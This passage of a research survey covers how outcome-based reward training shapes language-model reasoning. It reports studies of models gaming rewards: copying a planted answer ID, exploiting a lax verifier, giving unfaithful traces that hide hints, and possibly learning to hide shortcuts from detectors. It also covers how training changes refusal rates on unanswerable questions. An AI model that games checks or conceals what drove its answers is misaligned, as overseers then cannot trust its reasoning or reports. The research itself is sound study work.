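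Random rewards can strengthen a common habit because GRPO limits how much one update can change each token's probability, and this limit favours tokens that were already likely. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards no longer produced consistent gains.

The same rewards did little to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models and made some of them worse. Other researchers have since questioned what happened with Qwen.

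One objection is that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining, which is known as contamination. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a more recent set of problems, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly. Qwen clearly remembered many of the MATH-500 problems, though once it had filled in the missing text, it may have worked out some of the answers rather than recalling them.

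Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for this memory inside the model. They copied internal activity from a version trained with uninformative rewards into the original version, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this reproduced. The results suggested that a few middle layers trigger the recall of memorised answers. The researchers could increase or reduce the effect by turning certain neurons in that part of the network up or down. They found nothing similar in Llama. If they are right, the model learned during pretraining to treat the opening of a familiar problem as a cue for recall, and reward training made it respond to that cue more often.

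Another objection is that the reported starting scores are too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reward training, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than standard tests do. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when tested properly. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores higher without the chat template, the set of markers that formats a prompt as a conversation. Much of its apparent improvement after training came from adapting to the template.

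The training method may matter too. When Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave random rewards to models trained with update rules that lack GRPO's bias, performance stayed flat, as theory predicts. With GRPO, performance rose in one run and fell in another.

These explanations are hard to reconcile. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well, which contamination of Qwen can't explain. They also calculate that the bias in GRPO is too small to teach a model anything by itself. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports experiments with OLMo 2 and links the gains to what the starting model can already do with the information in the prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the debate and calls the question open because the experiments used different prompts, settings and models.

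Whatever the exact mechanism, a higher score on an old benchmark doesn't show that the reward taught the model to reason. *Spurious Rewards* recommends a training run with uninformative rewards as a control, to measure how much of a gain depends on rewarding correct answers.

That control also helps to show what correct rewards add. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage over the others. Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement on them. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher on these problems than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. (The rewards gave partial credit for answers that were close, because exact answers with many decimals were too rare to learn from.)

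### The argument that rewarded answers favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards improve reasoning even though no one checks the trace. Let α be the chance that a response with a correct trace ends in the right answer, β the same chance for a response with a flawed trace, and *p* the share of responses with correct traces. With a large group of responses, the average advantages under GRPO are

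correct trace: (1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ

flawed trace: −*p*(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so training makes correct traces more common. Suppose 20% of traces are correct, and that correct traces lead to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 30% of the time. The average advantages are then about +0.97 and −0.24.

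The assumption that α exceeds β is reasonable for most questions, since sound reasoning usually leads to better answers than unsound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when a bias from pretraining happens to produce the right answer, and that training could then reinforce the flawed reasoning.

Training can also make cue-following more common while the assumption holds, because β is an average over all flawed traces. Suppose 20% of responses use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, 20% follow a cue and are right 95% of the time, and the other 60% make plain errors and are right 10% of the time. Flawed traces then succeed 31% of the time on average, well below 90%, so the theorem applies and sound reasoning becomes more common. But the average reward across all responses is 0.43, and responses that follow the cue exceed it by more than sound ones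 do. Both therefore become more common as plain errors become rarer, and cue-following grows slightly faster.

Wen and colleagues also tested their view on real models. Earlier research found that a model without reward training can catch up with its reward-trained version if both get many tries at each question and one correct answer is enough. Some researchers concluded that reward training only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the first model's correct answers were lucky. This is plausible even for AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, because 1,024 random guesses, the most they allowed per question, would include the right answer about 64% of the time.

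They therefore counted a try as successful only if both the answer and the trace were correct, and had another language model judge the traces. By this measure, the reward-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of the original on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for any number of tries. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because the problems were published after the original model's training data was collected. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. The training questions had all been mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

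Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked the reasoning traces throughout. Among responses with correct answers, the share with correct traces rose from the first steps, which supports their theory. But after 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, and a substantial share of those correct answers still came with flawed reasoning. Nearly all answers to those questions then earn the same reward, so further training on them can do little to improve the reasoning.

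The main weakness of this evidence is the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that had to assess long solutions to difficult problems. Wen and colleagues had it check each trace several times and looked at some of the hardest cases by hand. Their conclusions held whether a trace needed one favourable verdict, a majority or all of them to count as valid. The judge could still have favoured the style of reward-trained models. A valid trace also doesn't prove that the model used that reasoning to reach its answer.

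### Problems without an answer key

New mathematics avoids both contamination and the problem of the judge. In 1946 Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The model could not have remembered a solution, because none was known, and the conjecture it could have repeated from earlier papers was false.

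Two months later, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute-force search. So blind trial and error is a poor explanation of this result too.

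These discoveries refute the strongest form of the claim about shortcuts, that the reasoning of such models is only ever surface matching. They are weaker evidence of what reward training contributes, because nobody outside the companies can compare these models with copies that had no reward training. Successes also get more attention than failed attempts, so the discoveries show what a model can do but not how often it does it.

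### Why one model can do both

Alam and Rastogi's two puzzles suggest that reward training can favour a different strategy for each kind of question. Difficulty doesn't determine whether a shortcut exists, so a model capable of research mathematics can still get an easy question wrong. No familiar phrase leads to a valid disproof of a conjecture, so the model has to reason through the problem or fail. But when the question is whether to walk or drive, a familiar pattern immediately supplies an answer that is usually good, so the model can answer without reasoning and miss the cases where the pattern is wrong.

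The train puzzles show the opposite pattern for the same reason. A list of trains is as easy to write for a hard puzzle as for a basic one, but finding the rule gets harder. GPT-5 mini at high effort solved nearly all the basic and easy puzzles by finding a rule, but on the hard ones it submitted 59 lists. GPT-5 found the rule more often and submitted one list.

Reward training also doesn't make every model careless about ordinary questions. DeepSeek R1 came close to the human raters in selectivity on everyday choices. How a model handles one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of how it handles another, whether that evidence is a geometry proof or a mistake about a car wash.

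## Written reasoning that does not determine the answer

Wen and colleagues checked whether traces were correct, which is one of three ways to assess them. A trace is valid if its steps support the answer, causally important if changing the steps changes the answer, and faithful if it mentions whatever influenced the answer, such as a hint in the prompt. A trace can have any one of these properties without the other two, as in these invented responses to the Natalia problem.

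| What the model does | Valid | Causally important | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers 72, but writes out the correct sum | Yes | No | No |
| Sees the user suggest 70, writes that half of 48 is 22, and adds | No | Yes | No |
| Writes that it remembers 72 from a well-known question set | No | No | Yes |

In the first response, replacing the written 24 with 20 would leave the answer at 72. In the second, the false step determines the total, but a reader can't tell where that step came from. An outcome reward would be 1 for the first and third responses and 0 for the second, without testing any of the three properties.

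### Cutting the trace short

One way to test causal importance is to stop a model partway through its trace and make it answer immediately. If it already gives the answer it would have given at the end, the remaining steps made no difference. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used this test to follow traces through reward training. Let *p*ₖ be the probability of the model's final answer after the first *k* tokens of the trace, and *p*ₙ the probability after all *n* tokens. Their measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is

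CIR = (1/*n*) Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*ₙ)

where the sum runs over every cutting point. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model gives 72 a probability of 0.9 wherever the trace stops, its CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 throughout the first half of the trace and 0.9 afterwards, its CIR is about 0.27 (with base-2 logarithms).

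A second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether another reader could get the answer from the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. SR is a weaker requirement than validity, because a trace can skip steps or point clearly to a wrong answer and still score 1. A low score is more informative because it means the trace is too vague to check.

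Yu and colleagues applied RLVR to three Qwen2.5 models and a Llama 3.2 model, all with at most 7 billion parameters. Their main results come from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and problems that a program can score. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model's answer was effectively fixed before it started the trace.

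In one task, the model had to apply a series of operations, such as mirroring and cropping, to a grid of numbers. Its accuracy improved while its traces shrank to general plans without the intermediate grids. On geometry problems, by contrast, the traces came to include the slopes and line equations that led to the answer, and both CIR and SR rose. Tasks that scored high on these measures before training also tended to score high afterwards, with a correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. This fits the idea that reward training mostly strengthens what a model already does.

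The researchers also trained the model to answer the same tasks without writing a trace. Where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training with traces, and on average slightly better. Where at least one measure had ended high, training with traces raised accuracy by 18 percentage points compared with training without them. So low scores seem to identify traces that the model could do without.

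However, they don't identify surface matching. A network might mirror and crop a grid correctly in its internal computation, and its answer would then change whenever the grid changed. Such a network is reading the grid, even if its written trace has no effect on the answer. Conversely, a model that writes "altogether means addition" and then adds is following a surface cue, although its trace does affect the answer.

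### Catching a planted cue

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of test on models known to have learned a shortcut. The researchers put the correct answer before each mathematics problem, disguised as the problem's ID number, and trained models with an outcome reward. The models learned to copy the ID, and failed when the researchers replaced it with a wrong number.

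Their traces still looked like attempts to solve the problem. One problem asks how many ways seven books can be arranged on a shelf under certain conditions. The answer and the ID were both 48. The model wrote that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 is 48, but the product is 96.

To detect such responses, Wang and colleagues cut each trace at several points, forced an answer at each, and plotted the average reward against the share of the trace the model had written. A model that copies the ID can earn the reward after a small part of the trace, while an ordinarily trained model needs nearly all of it. The area under this curve, which they call the TRACE score, is therefore larger for the model that copies the ID. They flagged a response if its score was above the average for the same model before reward training.

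They compared TRACE with a much larger model that read the traces for signs of cheating. In one mathematics test, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0, while the larger model levelled off at about 0.7. (F1 combines the share of shortcuts a method catches with the share of its flagged cases that are really shortcuts.) On programming tasks whose prompts openly gave the solution, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1.

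In another experiment, the verifier accepted any negative number as correct. One model calculated 115,200 and then answered −115,200. A reader would find almost nothing to object to in its trace, but models trained this way already gave negative answers when the researchers cut the trace early.

An early correct answer can also have an innocent cause. The model may have solved an easy problem quickly and continued writing, or guessed from the options in a multiple-choice question. The method also assumes that the model didn't use the shortcut before reward training. A high score is best treated as a reason to test a response further, for example by changing the suspected cue.

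### Right answers without a derivation

A model may already remember an answer without anyone planting it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with an outcome reward. They sorted its correct answers with unsound working into six types. Some were right by coincidence, as when cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4. In others, the model generalised from a few cases or divided by an unknown without checking that it wasn't zero.

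In the type called Miracle Steps, the correct result appears without a derivation. One problem asked for all pairs of functions that satisfy a certain equation. The model tried two pairs that failed, then suddenly wrote down the correct pair. It checked that pair only for *n* = 1 before declaring it the only solution.

To find out where such results come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without writing out its reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the benchmark, these included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the problems. On AIME, 64 random guesses would include it 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of the problems on which it had produced a Miracle Step and 63% of those with other faults.

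This suggests that the model can sometimes reach the answer without the written derivation, and the researchers consider memorisation a likely contributor. But they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. Sixty-four attempts also give the model many chances to include the correct answer, which may not be the one it would have chosen. For one AIME problem whose answer is 540, the other candidates included 480, 600 and 1,080, which looks more like rough estimation than recall.

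Stronger models made the same kinds of error less often. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems that the small model had solved only by unsound routes. On these, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers had unsound working, compared with 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These rates would probably be lower on ordinary problems, because the researchers chose ones where such errors are likely.

### Whether a search counts as reasoning

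Ren and colleagues' judges flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions. These figures include solutions with wrong answers. When the researchers counted only the strongest version in each model family, the rates fell to 16.1% for competition problems and 26.3% for Humanity's Last Exam. Factors besides difficulty also matter, since the rate was only 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark. PHYBench answers are usually formulas, which may be harder to guess and check than whole numbers.

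Whether a technique counts as a shortcut depends on its role in the solution. Ren and colleagues accept trial and error if it is a recognised method for the problem and the search covers every possibility. They reject it if it replaces the step the problem was meant to test or leaves other answers possible. In one case, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and checked that the percentage matched, but never calculated the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), which a sound solution would have done to rule them out.

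By that standard, the search for six consecutive primes seems unfairly classified. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation, so once the model had found six numbers that multiply to the given number and confirmed that they were consecutive primes, its answer had to be right. The solution was valid, though it didn't demonstrate the number theory the question was meant to test. That matters to someone measuring such knowledge, but it isn't evidence that the reasoning was empty.

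Other flagged solutions can't be defended this way. Asked for the longest possible tour of 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle, a model presented a formula as well known and checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points. Those three cases don't prove the formula, but the model substituted 1,038 into it to get its answer.

Treating every numerical search and enumeration as legitimate would remove only about 11% of the flagged solutions. About two thirds of the flagged physics solutions relied on a formula the model had guessed or recalled, and 60% of the flagged chemistry solutions relied on a guessed or recalled answer. These shares are approximate because an earlier version of the judge often classified the type of shortcut differently from human experts.

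Ren and colleagues also asked three models for a rigorous derivation and let them decline if they had none. With the strictest prompt, the share of correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share that were both correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models declined 22.5% of the problems, so they usually had no derivation to replace the shortcut. But on competition mathematics, one of the prompts raised the share of sound correct solutions from 51.9% to 56.2%, so in some of those cases the models could have reasoned properly from the start.

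The researchers suspect that RLVR encourages these shortcuts, but they didn't test this. Their comparison of model versions gives the idea mixed support. The share of flagged solutions fell from 49.5% in GPT-5.1 to 37.0% in GPT-5.4, and Gemini's share also fell across three versions. Claude Opus's share fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. Developers change many things besides the amount of reward training between versions, so these trends can't isolate its effect.

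### What traces leave out

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question and, if the model switches to the hinted answer, checking whether its trace acknowledges the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Chen, Benton and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Outcome-based reward training improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

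Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. Some hints cited a Stanford professor, and others supposedly revealed the answer key. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. The traces included an acknowledgment of the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

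DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. This doesn't show that the model had become more faithful, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed since the first test. The results also depend on the choice of judge, as a second method of classifying the same 10,276 cases put the overall rate at 82.6%.

How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged it in 35.5% of cases when it was presented as their own earlier answer, compared with 79.4% when it was an answer obtained through unauthorised access. A trace that faithfully reports one influence is therefore weak evidence that the model would acknowledge another.

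Users who read only the final response learn even less. In a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, but the hint may be missing because final responses are short and focus on justifying the answer.

Reward training mainly strengthens cues that lead to right answers, so tests that use wrong hints may not show how models treat those cues. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles. Part of this gap may be harmless, because a model that solves a puzzle itself has less reason to mention a hint that agrees with its answer. But if the rest comes from models using hints without acknowledging them, written reasoning is least informative about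 the cues that earn rewards.

### When the trace does affect the answer

Models cannot do some tasks without written steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved this for long chains, assuming a standard conjecture. The experiments that found decorative traces also found useful ones. Yu and colleagues found that traces clearly helped on some tasks, and the models that Wang and colleagues trained in the ordinary way rarely earned the reward until the trace was almost complete.

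A shortcut can also be easier to detect when a model has to write out reasoning to use it. Wang and colleagues made some hints harder to use by replacing a number such as 12 with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3. The models took longer to learn the shortcut, and because they had to write out the calculation, the model that read their traces detected it more easily.

Another way to test whether written steps matter is to put a mistake in them. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school arithmetic problem and asked them to finish it. Some of these solutions contained an inserted error, such as 9 × 4 = 15. The errors made small models lose 50% to 60% of their accuracy, while larger ones lost far less. Unnecessary extra steps reduced even the smallest models' accuracy by at most 6%. The small models were clearly using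 the written numbers, though the solutions came from the researchers rather than the models themselves.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disturbed the traces of nine open reasoning models with material such as false facts, random characters and passages from Wikipedia, then had each model continue its own trace. The models still reached the right answer in most cases, and larger models recovered more reliably.

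The model may have recovered by ignoring a damaged step that never mattered, or by using the trace closely enough to find and repair the damage. Much of the evidence favours repair. After a false claim about multiplying by nine, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. Expressions of doubt became more common after most kinds of disturbance, and models often needed many more steps to finish. Unrelated Wikipedia text lengthened the traces by 53% to 665%, depending on the model.

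Von Recum and colleagues also added the word "Wait" after each disturbance in a set of logic problems. This raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when the disturbance was the opening of an unrelated trace, inserted early, but most other gains were below 4 points. A model that ignored its trace would not have benefited from the extra word.

Even harmless rewording lowered accuracy. When another model paraphrased the trace so far, it removed many expressions of doubt. The reasoning models then continued in the same confident style, and their accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other disturbance. Early paraphrasing also made several models' traces about 60% shorter. The trace therefore influenced the answer partly through its style, which a reader checking only the logic would miss.

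The first explanation still applies to some cases. The researchers used only problems that every model had solved, and most disturbances altered just the latest step, leaving the correct steps before it in place. The model may already have had the answer by then. Disturbances earlier in the reasoning did more harm, as we would expect if this were so. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also reports cases in which DeepSeek R1's final answer did not result from its trace.

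Combining the two methods could distinguish between the explanations. If a model answers correctly when forced to answer immediately after a disturbance, the damaged step didn't matter, but if it answers correctly only after writing a correction, the trace helped produce the answer.

### Rewarding the steps

Mang and colleagues tried to prevent unsound solutions by rewarding the written reasoning. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric listing what a sound solution would need, while allowing for different methods. The researchers then trained a small model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubric, and used that score in place of the outcome reward.

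The researchers gave each trained model up to 1,024 tries at every AIME 2024 problem. The model trained with the outcome reward found at least one solution with a correct answer and sound working for 26.7% of the problems, compared with 62.6% for the model trained with the rubric reward. Miracle Steps across the test problems fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Small errors that didn't affect the answer increased from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed working.

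Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the small scoring model and judged the final results, so any type of error it tended to miss could have affected all three. Human checks found that its judgements were fairly reliable and didn't favour the rubric-trained model. The researchers didn't compare the rubrics with having Gemini score solutions directly, so the benefit may come from Gemini's ability and not from the rubrics. Of the solutions to which the small scoring model gave full marks, 17.6% were unsound. In longer training, a model might learn to produce flawed working that gets full marks. DeepSeek had avoided neural graders because of this risk.

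Rewarding valid steps doesn't make them causally important, since a model could remember the answer and learn to write a better derivation for it. Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they used eight tasks on which both measures had fallen close to 0, and fine-tuned the original model on o3-mini traces without the final answers before reward training. Using 64 traces raised the final CIR from 0.05 to about 0.4 and the final SR from less than 0.1 to about 0.65. Final accuracy also generally rose with the number of traces, from about 30% with none to as much as 63%.

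The second remedy needs no expert traces. The researchers added either CIR or SR to the outcome reward, and improving one generally improved the other while accuracy stayed about the same. A model could easily earn the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, so they also used a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

Wang and colleagues warn that penalising early correct answers could teach a model to hide its shortcut until the trace is complete. Rewarding CIR may create a similar incentive, because a model can raise its score by letting the cue take effect only at the last step. Changing a relevant fact in the question would still reveal the shortcut, because the model's answer would follow the cue and stay the same.

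## When real prompts differ from training questions

Suppose a cue gives the right answer on 95% of the training questions but on only 60% of the prompts people send after release, while reading gives the right answer on 90% of both. In training the cue earns 5 points more than reading, so the two-strategy model predicts that the reward will strengthen it. In use, the same cue costs 30 points. If *s* is the share of responses that follow the cue, then

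accuracy in training = 0.90 + 0.05*s*

accuracy in use = 0.90 − 0.30*s*

Each time training shifts another 10% of responses from reading to the cue, the training score rises by half a percentage point and accuracy in use falls by three. A model that reads makes mistakes on 10% of questions both in training and in use, while one that relies entirely on the cue makes mistakes on 5% in training and 40% in use.

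The developer may not notice, because a benchmark's test questions usually come from the same source as its training questions. The cue then also points to the right answer on about 95% of the test questions, so the change looks like progress.

More realistic training questions can reverse the effect. If a share *m* of them resembles real prompts, the cue's accuracy in training is 0.95 − 0.35*m*, which drops below reading's 0.90 once *m* exceeds one seventh. A smaller share is enough if the cue is always wrong on the added questions. Reading then earns more reward once they exceed about 1 in 19 of the training questions.

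These numbers are invented, but tests on altered questions can show how much accuracy real models lose.

### Familiar problems with one fact changed

For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. In another, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and get one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version has four fish, so they can be four people.

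Nine models answered every riddle and every altered version ten times, and 100 people answered six problems each.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

The overall scores are almost the same, so a test that mixed the two kinds of problem would not have shown the difference. When models got an altered riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick 90.8% of the time.

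The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and the models that remembered more riddles solved more of them. When a model recalled a riddle better, it was more likely to solve that riddle (odds ratio 1.43) but less likely to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). We would expect this if the familiar wording cues a remembered answer.

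None of the models used extended reasoning. They gave one answer and one sentence of explanation, so we can learn little from the results about the long traces that reward training encourages. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people had no time limit and the researchers excluded answers from anyone who already knew the riddle, which left the people with no remembered answer to mislead them. Not every model had this fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% of all the problems right and usually switched to a literal answer when the trick was gone.

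Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, did test models that write long traces. Their benchmark, RoR-Bench, contains 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, most of them at primary-school level. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the model must say when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. The last column of the table gives scores on the altered problems when the prompt also said that the problem was correct and that the model should follow its literal wording.

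| | Original | Altered | Altered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long trace | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no long trace | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, long trace | 81.9% | 23.8% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no long trace | 73.7% | 21.4% | 27.5% |

The results from the two models tested both with and without a long trace are the most informative. The trace raised Gemini's score by 8 points on the original problems but by only 2 on the altered ones, and Claude did slightly worse on the altered problems with a trace than without one. So these models could write a page of reasoning without taking into account that the cars were driving apart.

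The size of the drop should be treated with some caution. The researchers chose original problems that leading models could already solve, which raised the scores in the first column. GPT-4o graded the answers but solved only 21% of the altered problems itself, so it may have graded some answers incorrectly. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones probably do better.

Neither study compared a model before and after reward training. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which don't write long traces, also lost more than 50 points on RoR-Bench. Pretraining on many copies of the original problems may be enough to produce the error. The RoR-Bench results do suggest that the training behind DeepSeek-R1 and o1 didn't remove it.

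### Missing information

If someone deletes the number 48 from the Natalia problem, a model should ask for the missing number instead of answering 72. RLVR doesn't reward asking when every training question has an answer.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect by training four models with at most 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, then testing them on questions that can't be answered. Every prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. All four models refused less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards, and the other three ended at 1% or less. None of the models had refused very often before training, so the drop is large in relative terms but smaller in percentage points.

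In one of their test problems, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem says that the numbers begin with 1, which makes the erased number 7. The test version omits that fact, so the numbers could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased. The trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Its arithmetic was correct, but nothing in the problem supported the assumption.

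Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training questions with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. OpenAI's o3-mini had made the unanswerable questions from ordinary problems, for example by deleting a fact or making it vague. The table compares ordinary training with the mixed version. Problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, showed the largest losses of the five solvable sets.

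| | Refusals, ordinary | Refusals, mixed | AMC score, ordinary | AMC score, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |

Most losses on the other solvable sets were 5 points or less. The AMC set has only 40 problems, so a 10-point loss is four problems. Excessive caution may not have caused the losses, since the smallest model lost the most but hardly learned to refuse.

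The refusal rate depended heavily on the share of unanswerable questions. With 1%, Qwen2.5-7B still refused less than 20% of the time on average across the unanswerable tests. With 10% it reached about 80%, and with 30% about 95%. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a model solves half of the answerable questions and recognises every unanswerable one, but sometimes refuses an answerable one by mistake. If 1% of the questions are unanswerable, wrongly refusing just over 2% of the answerable ones cancels the benefit. If 10% are unanswerable, the model can wrongly refuse up to 22% of the answerable ones and still earn more reward than if it never refused, so even a rough ability to tell the two kinds apart increases its reward.

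Too many unanswerable questions create the opposite incentive. Once they exceed a third of the training set, the same model gets more reward for refusing every question than for answering every question. In the experiment, making half the training questions unanswerable lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

The training also affected how the model answered questions outside mathematics. On SelfAware, a set of factual questions such as where all aliens live, Qwen2.5-7B's refusals rose from 1% after ordinary training to 94% after mixed training. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge. But they used only the unanswerable questions from SelfAware, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. This worry is realistic, because Bottman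 and Oblomkov's models learned to report bugs in correct programs. A fair test would pair each unanswerable question with a similar answerable one.

The evidence that the models read the problems is stronger for mathematics, because they mostly kept solving the solvable problems while refusing the unsolvable ones. The improvement also carried over to word problems written by people, so the models can't have relied only on quirks of o3-mini's editing. However, two of the researchers checked a sample and judged that 87% of o3-mini's changes had worked, so some of the training signal was wrong and may have rewarded the models for giving up on problems they could have solved.

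RoR-Bench includes 32 text problems with no solution, such as one asking which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows on a windy day. DeepSeek-R1 handled 3% of them correctly and o1 14%. When given an instruction to read literally and an example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 improved from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11%.

A model that answers a question with missing information may not have noticed the gap, or it may have noticed and guessed anyway. The answer looks the same in both cases. A model that doesn't notice has to learn to check whether it has enough information, while one that notices and guesses may only need a reward for saying that something is missing. Asking the model afterwards whether anything was missing would help distinguish the two, though a leading question could prompt it to find a gap it had overlooked.

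### No valid option

People also ask questions that offer only wrong choices. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) tested models on simple sums with two wrong answers, such as 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4, and told them to reply only with A or B. A response passed if it pointed out the problem or gave the correct sum. GPT-4o chose correctly every time when one option was right, but it never passed when both were wrong. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, passed 42% of the time.

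Some developers had released their models at several stages of training, so the researchers could compare the stages. Qwen2-Math-7B passed 99% of the time after pretraining and 16% in its final version. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 41% to 0%. DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92% to 12% after fine-tuning on instructions, then rose to 100% after further training, which the researchers class as learning from human preferences. Later training can therefore suppress the ability or restore it. The researchers were studying instruction tuning and preference training rather than rewards from an answer key, so the comparison isn't direct evidence about RLVR.

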